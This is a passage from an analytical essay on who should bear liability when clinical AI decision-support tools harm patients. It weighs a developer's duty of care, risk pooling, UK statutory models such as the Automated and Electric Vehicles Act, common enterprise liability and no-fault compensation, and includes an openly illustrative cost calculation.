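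These figures support the claim that an AI system can find diagnoses that a generalist would miss. However, Park notes a criticism by the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would handle cases this hard in a real hospital. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the test was a simulation and did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on research with real patients.

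The fairness argument has another gap, because the comparison shows only who reached the right diagnosis more often. Premise 3 is about whether a doctor can recognise a wrong diagnosis, which may be much easier. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may still know that the patient's biopsy rules it out. MAI-DxO was wrong in about one hard case in six, and the scores do not show how many of those mistakes a doctor would have caught.

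Evidence from simpler systems is mixed. Prictor cites research in which clinicians disabled or ignored between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-interaction alerts, mostly because there were so many. She also reports that software meant to stop overdoses of high-risk drugs at Korea's largest acute hospital let through nine orders above the maximum dose during the study period. The researchers re-examined the program and found that a programming error was the cause. After they corrected it, no more such orders appeared. Expertise also matters. The South Korean oncologist noticed that Watson had cited the wrong kind of study, while the generalists in Mongolia followed nearly everything it suggested.

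The objection therefore holds for errors that a routine check would reveal, such as the second beta-blocker in Prictor's scenario. Smith and colleagues largely concede this, since they would hold clinicians responsible for reckless decisions and for following obviously dangerous advice. The objection fails when the clinician has nothing to check the output against. Premise 3 is true of some errors and some clinicians, but measurement may show that "often" is too strong.

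### Whether explanations would restore control

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their argument would have "less bite" if AI systems could explain their advice, because clinicians might then be able to judge it. They cite Rudin, who wants AI in high-stakes decisions to be interpretable, and the European Union's AI Act, which they expected to require clear and adequate information for users. But they doubt that any explanation will be adequate for long. A clinician would learn too little from a short explanation and could not absorb a full account of a complex system. They think training would help but would not remove the uncertainty about any particular output.

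Their doubts are reasonable, but they assume that a clinician has to understand how a system reached its advice in order to check it. The physicians whom Mansi and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted the relevant clinical guidelines and published trials to appear beside the recommendation, along with contact details for a specialist who could give an independent opinion. All but one would have made a decision first and consulted the AI afterwards. These checks don't require a transparent algorithm, but they take time, and a hospital may have bought the system to save time. They would also be of little use with a tool that finds patterns in a scan that no specialist can see, so here too the objection holds for only some systems.

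### A second duty beside the clinician's

Prictor, who is neutral between clinicians and developers, gives arguments for and against a developer's duty. One argument for it is that the harm can be as serious as death and is foreseeable, because the software's recommendations are designed to reach the patient, even if only through a clinician. Another is that the developer can reduce the risk through proper testing. The arguments against it are that the patient relies on the clinician rather than the software, and that the developer has no control over what the clinician does and no direct relationship with the patient. She also worries that a developer's duty might dilute the clinician's, leaving an area of medical practice in which doctors no longer owed their patients reasonable care.

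The concern that a developer's duty would dilute the clinician's responsibility is the weakest of these. Two parties can owe duties to the same person, and the law on contribution divides the cost between them. Smith and colleagues say that a developer's responsibility would not relieve the clinician of hers. Prictor's worry would be justified only if a machine made and carried out the decision alone, which she treats as an extreme case.

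Her point about reliance is stronger but incomplete, because the clinician on whom the patient relies may be relying on the software. The strength of the point about control depends on the system's design. Prictor observes that clinicians can usually dismiss an alert, and that a duty would be easier to establish if the system forced them to follow it. The high rate of ignored alerts helps the developer because it shows that clinicians exercise a choice, but it also makes it harder for the developer to say that it expected them to examine every alert carefully.

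Smith and Fotheringham have not overcome the objection about proximity, at least for software whose advice a clinician can easily check. But many newer tools fall between an alert that a doctor can dismiss and a command that she must obey. A radiologist, for example, may be free to overrule a finding but unable to assess it. The developer can then hardly argue that her judgement separates its product from the patient. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes a similar view, tying a possible duty to errors that are hard to detect.

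## How risk pooling would work and what the alternatives are

If courts recognised a developer's duty of care, patients could seek compensation from developers, but only by suing them. Smith and Fotheringham present risk pooling as a quicker alternative in the abstract of their 2020 article, and Smith explains the scheme briefly in her 2021 workshop paper.

### Claiming from the pool

Before clinicians began using an AI system, everyone involved in designing, deploying and using it would agree how to compensate any patient it harmed. They would pay into an insurance pool for that system alone. Smith prefers separate pools to a larger one covering several developers' systems because she thinks they would be simpler and more transparent. An injured patient would claim against the pool. A court might then examine how the law applied to each contributor, and each would pay according to its share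 of liability.

In Prictor's case, the dead man's estate would claim from the pool for the prescribing software. It would not have to choose between suing the clinician and suing the developer, or pay an expert to read the code. The family would not have to wait for the hospital and the developer to settle whether the untested alert or the unchecked medication record mattered more.

Smith does not say what a patient would have to prove. If the pool required evidence of negligence, it would save claimants little time. She says patients could claim easily and start their recovery sooner, which suggests a lighter test, perhaps only that the AI system contributed to the harm. Under that test, the pool would pay some patients who would lose in court, such as one whose clinician had reasonably trusted a well-tested tool.

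The rule on contributions is a more serious difficulty. If each party's share follows its legal liability, and the developer owes patients no duty, the developer's share may be nothing. Smith also describes the members of the pool as stakeholders who have a duty of care, which assumes that developers already have one. She would let ethical considerations as well as precedent determine contributions, which could avoid the problem. But a developer in a strong legal position would then have to agree to pay more than the law required.

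Smith seems at first to have expected developers to agree to risk pooling. The abstract of her thesis, *Artificial intelligence use in clinical decision-making*, describes pooling as an opportunity for developers to accept responsibility. It draws on contractarian theories, which hold that rules are justified if the people subject to them would agree to them. Smith and colleagues add that developers have a commercial reason to agree, because they need clinicians to have confidence in their products. This might persuade a new company looking for its first hospital customers, but probably not one whose product hospitals already depend on.

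By 2024 Fotheringham and Smith had concluded that courts could not create risk pooling and that Parliament would have to legislate. A statute could make developers contribute to the pool whether or not they owed patients a duty, but Fotheringham and Smith do not set out what it should contain.

The *Bioethics* article also adds "clinical institutions" to those who should share responsibility, whereas the 2020 abstract mentions only clinicians and developers. Including hospitals makes sense because they choose the systems, train the staff and influence how much time a clinician has to check an output. They would usually pay the clinician's share anyway.

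### What a pool might cost

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose clinicians use a system 200,000 times a year, one use in 50,000 causes harm that the pool must compensate, and the average payment is £250,000. The pool would pay four claims a year on average, costing £1 million in total, or £5 per use.

Four is the average number of claims. If the claims are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The number would therefore typically vary by about two, or 50 per cent. A common fund for 25 such systems would face an average of 100 claims, and that number would typically vary by about ten, or 10 per cent.

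| | One system | 25 systems together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | 4 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 2 claims (50%) | 10 claims (10%) |
| Expected cost per year | £1 million | £25 million |
| Money needed to cover 99 years in 100 | £2.25 million | £31 million |

To have a 99 per cent chance of covering a year's claims, the single pool needs access to more than twice its expected cost, while the common fund needs only about a quarter more than its expected cost. The separate pools Smith prefers are therefore expensive, especially for a small developer whose system has few users.

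Separate pools do show which systems cause harm, and the developer of a safe system would not subsidise a dangerous competitor. A common fund could keep much of this advantage by charging developers different rates, but one year's claims would be a poor guide to the right rate. The system in the example would produce six or more claims in about one year in five by chance alone, so a 50 per cent rise in a single year would not show that it had become more dangerous.

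When software repeats a mistake, one fault can lead to many claims. The alert in Prictor's case could have misfired for any heart attack patient who was taking a dual-effect medicine. If a faulty update harmed 40 patients before anyone noticed, the pool in the example would owe £10 million, or ten years' contributions. A common fund could absorb that loss more easily, unless many of its systems relied on the same underlying model and failed together. A pool for a single system would need an outside insurer to cover rare but very large losses.

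### Two Acts as models

Fotheringham and Smith cite two statutes as examples of the kind of scheme they want. One is section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, which deals with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. A person exposed to asbestos in several jobs may be unable to show which exposure caused the disease. *Fairchild* relaxed the rules on causation for such cases, but in *Barker v Corus* (2006) the House of Lords made each employer liable only for its contribution to the risk. Parliament swiftly intervened, as Pinsent Masons' *Sienkiewicz v Greif* describes. Under the Act, each responsible party is now liable for all the damage and can seek a contribution from the others.

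Section 3 remains in force, but it is narrow. The At Work Partnership reports that the claimant in *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a lung cancer case, recovered only part of the damages because the section did not apply and each defendant owed only its own portion.

Like risk pooling, Section 3 lets the victim obtain full compensation and leaves the defendants to divide the cost. But it creates no fund, and as the UK Supreme Court explained in *Sienkiewicz*, it applies only to those who exposed the victim in breach of duty. A similar section for clinical AI would not cover a developer that owed patients no duty. The Mesothelioma Act 2014 may be a closer model, because it provides payments for people who cannot sue any employer or insurer. But that scheme still requires that an employer exposed the person negligently or in breach of statutory duty.

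The second statute is the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Under section 2, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road in Great Britain, the insurer is liable for the damage. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Clyde & Co note in *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 completes journey and receives Royal Assent* (2018) that the person in the driving seat can claim too, and that the insurer can then recover the money from vehicle and software manufacturers. This part of the Act came into force in April 2021 and covers vehicles on a government list. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for an authorisation scheme to replace the list.

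This is much closer to what Smith describes, because the victim receives compensation before the insurer and the manufacturers argue about fault. The Act also covers accidents that the vehicle only partly caused, which would be important in medicine, where a clinician and an AI system often both contribute to a mistake. But the insurer can recover only from someone who is already liable under the common law or product liability law, as HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains. If Parliament copied the rule for hospitals, an insurer that had paid a patient would face the same obstacles that hospitals now face in recovering from the developer. The Act therefore supports paying patients first, but it does not show how to make developers contribute.

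### What developers would add to NHS cover

NHS trusts already pool the risk of clinical negligence. Under the Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts, which NHS Resolution runs, trusts contribute each year to a common fund that meets claims against them. The scheme covers clinical care in general, so it is more stable than a pool for one AI system would be. It can also pay a claim without anyone having to decide whether the mistake was the software's.

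Contributions from developers would not make payment more certain, since an NHS patient who wins a claim already has a defendant who can afford to pay, but they might save public money. If the developer in the example paid half the cost, the NHS would save £500,000 a year, unless the developer raised its price by £2.50 per use, which it might well do. Gerhard Wagner, quoted in Benny Chan's *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022), argued that manufacturers who pay for insurance for robots will pass the cost on to buyers or operators. The developer would still have some reason to improve its product, because a dangerous system would cost more to insure than a safer competitor.

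A test that did not require negligence would make a bigger difference to patients. The existing scheme does not compensate someone harmed by a reasonable decision unless another ground of liability applies, but a pool with this test could. Somebody would then have to decide whether an AI system had contributed to, say, a missed cancer. Unless the rules were clear, a trust might pay into two funds whose administrators each expected the other fund to cover the claim.

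### Changing the tools instead

Scholars appear to have published little direct criticism of risk pooling. The closest is a short passage by Lawton and colleagues, who accept that pooling might stop clinicians from becoming liability sinks but object that it would not change the software's design. A system that gives a single recommendation to accept or reject may still leave little room for what the patient wants.

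Lawton and colleagues would prefer AI systems to inform a conversation between doctor and patient. In their diabetes example, the software might predict the patient's blood test results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, and the doctor and patient would then choose together. A more advanced system could talk to the patient directly about his worries over starting insulin, and explain its view to the doctor much as a specialist colleague would. They argue that clinicians would be more comfortable accepting liability for decisions they understood and controlled.

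Better design could prevent some injuries, whereas pooling mainly pays for them afterwards. Better design would also weaken the complaint that clinicians are liable for decisions they did not really make. But a doctor may be no better able to check a risk that an AI predicts than a drug that it recommends. Smith and colleagues likewise argue that their concern also applies, perhaps to a lesser extent, to opaque systems that give only probabilities.

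A patient injured because of a wrong prediction would still need compensation. Lawton and colleagues recognise this and suggest reforming product liability law to deal with defective AI advice. Hospitals could adopt both the group's designs and risk pooling, so the group's argument is a reason not to rely on pooling alone.

### Holding everyone liable together

Benny Chan, writing about American law, would treat doctors, hospitals and the manufacturers of a clinical AI system as a common enterprise. All of them would be strictly liable for any harm the system caused, so a patient would not have to prove that any of them was negligent. American courts have used the idea in consumer protection cases to treat a group of interrelated companies as one business, and David Vladeck had already proposed applying it to driverless cars.

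Chan includes hospitals partly because they are well placed to collect reports of AI errors and train staff. Chan argues that doctors belong in the enterprise too because they benefit from using AI. Sundholm (2025), in *Frontiers of Medtech*, later discussed common enterprise liability for medical systems that are opaque and continue to adapt.

For patients, this has clear advantages over risk pooling, because it removes the need to prove fault and makes the manufacturer liable without a new duty of care. It answers Smith and Fotheringham's complaint less well, because a clinician who had done nothing wrong would be liable along with everyone else. English courts would also struggle to adopt it, because the Supreme Court requires them to extend negligence in small steps, so it would probably need legislation too.

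Chan cites the 2020 article only on insurance. In it, Smith and Fotheringham doubted whether an arrangement is really enterprise liability if an insurer pays a claim instead of those who caused the harm. The same doubt applies to their own proposal, which also relies on insurance. Smith accepts that pooling does not in itself make AI safer, but she expects that the contributions would give developers a financial reason to build systems that clinicians can interpret, to make the systems' failings visible and to train users. That would work only if safer behaviour reduced a member's contribution. Developers would also have to find cover, and a 2018 article that Chan cites reported that technology companies' usual professional insurance excluded bodily injury.

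Tying contributions to liability could encourage the wrong behaviour. In the economic model in Alex Chan's *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (2026), developers can design both the medical recommendation and the record on which future liability depends. A developer might, for example, require clinicians to tick a box confirming that they had checked the patient's notes, which could move liability from the developer to the clinicians without making the recommendations more accurate. The model favours negligence in some conditions, and strict liability or no liability in others. Smith does not specify how contributions would be calculated, and her claim about incentives is therefore plausible for some methods and doubtful for others.

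### Paying without asking about fault

Under no-fault compensation, patients would not have to prove negligence. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) argue in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* that AI strengthens the case for it. Theirs is a rival proposal rather than a reply to Smith and Fotheringham, whom they do not cite.

New Zealand has had a no-fault scheme for personal injury since 1974. Patients cannot sue for damages, but they can claim compensation for a treatment injury that was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment. Claims handlers gather the evidence, and patients can appeal against their decision. General taxation and a levy on earners fund the payments. From 1992 patients had to show medical error, but a reform in 2005 removed that requirement. More patients received compensation as a result, and the cost rose.

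Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department whose patient has chest pain. She believes that the department's AI system diagnoses chest pain more accurately than the average cardiologist. The system gives a 76 per cent probability of one condition, which fits the patient's symptoms, and she starts the recommended treatment. But the patient has a much less likely condition, for which that treatment is very risky.

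Holm and colleagues think that doctors who rely on wrong advice in such circumstances are usually not negligent. They conclude that as AI systems improve, fewer patients should be harmed by errors, but those who are harmed will find it harder to get compensation.

Smith and Fotheringham also do not think it would help to judge an AI system against other systems, as a court judges a doctor against other doctors. Two systems might each identify 97 per cent of patients with a particular cancer but miss different patients. If one system misses a cancer that the other would have caught, that does not show that the first is substandard. A no-fault scheme avoids this comparison because the only questions are whether the outcome was unexpected and whether it was harmful.

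Their proposed fund could take contributions from the state, developers or both. It could also take over patients' legal rights and try to recover money from a developer whose design had caused the harm. The fund would be close to Smith's pool if the pool pays without proof of negligence, although a national fund would be more stable than a separate one for each system. The fund could recover money only if the developer was liable to the patient, so compulsory contributions would more reliably make developers pay.

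Cost is the usual obstacle. Suppose that, besides the four harms in the earlier example, there were 12 that nobody could have prevented by taking reasonable care. Compensating all 16 at the same average payment would raise the cost from £5 to £20 per use. Parliament could limit the bill by paying less for each injury. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, sketches an American statute of this kind, modelled on workers' compensation. It would pay benefits on a fixed schedule, and injured people would lose their right to sue under state law.

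Critics also argue that no-fault schemes weaken deterrence because they do not allocate blame. That objection has less force here, since the current law already puts little pressure on developers. A harder problem may be deciding which outcomes count as unexpected. A system with 97 per cent accuracy will predictably miss some cancers, even though no individual patient expects theirs to be missed.

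A scheme limited to AI would also treat similar patients differently. If a radiologist working alone missed a tumour, the patient would have to prove negligence, while a patient whose radiologist had used an AI system would not. A risk pool that pays without proof of fault would create the same difference. Holm and colleagues expect an AI scheme to cover a growing share of claims and perhaps lead to no-fault compensation for all medical injuries. Compensating all injuries this way would end the unequal treatment, but the state would face the full cost that has prevented such schemes from being adopted.
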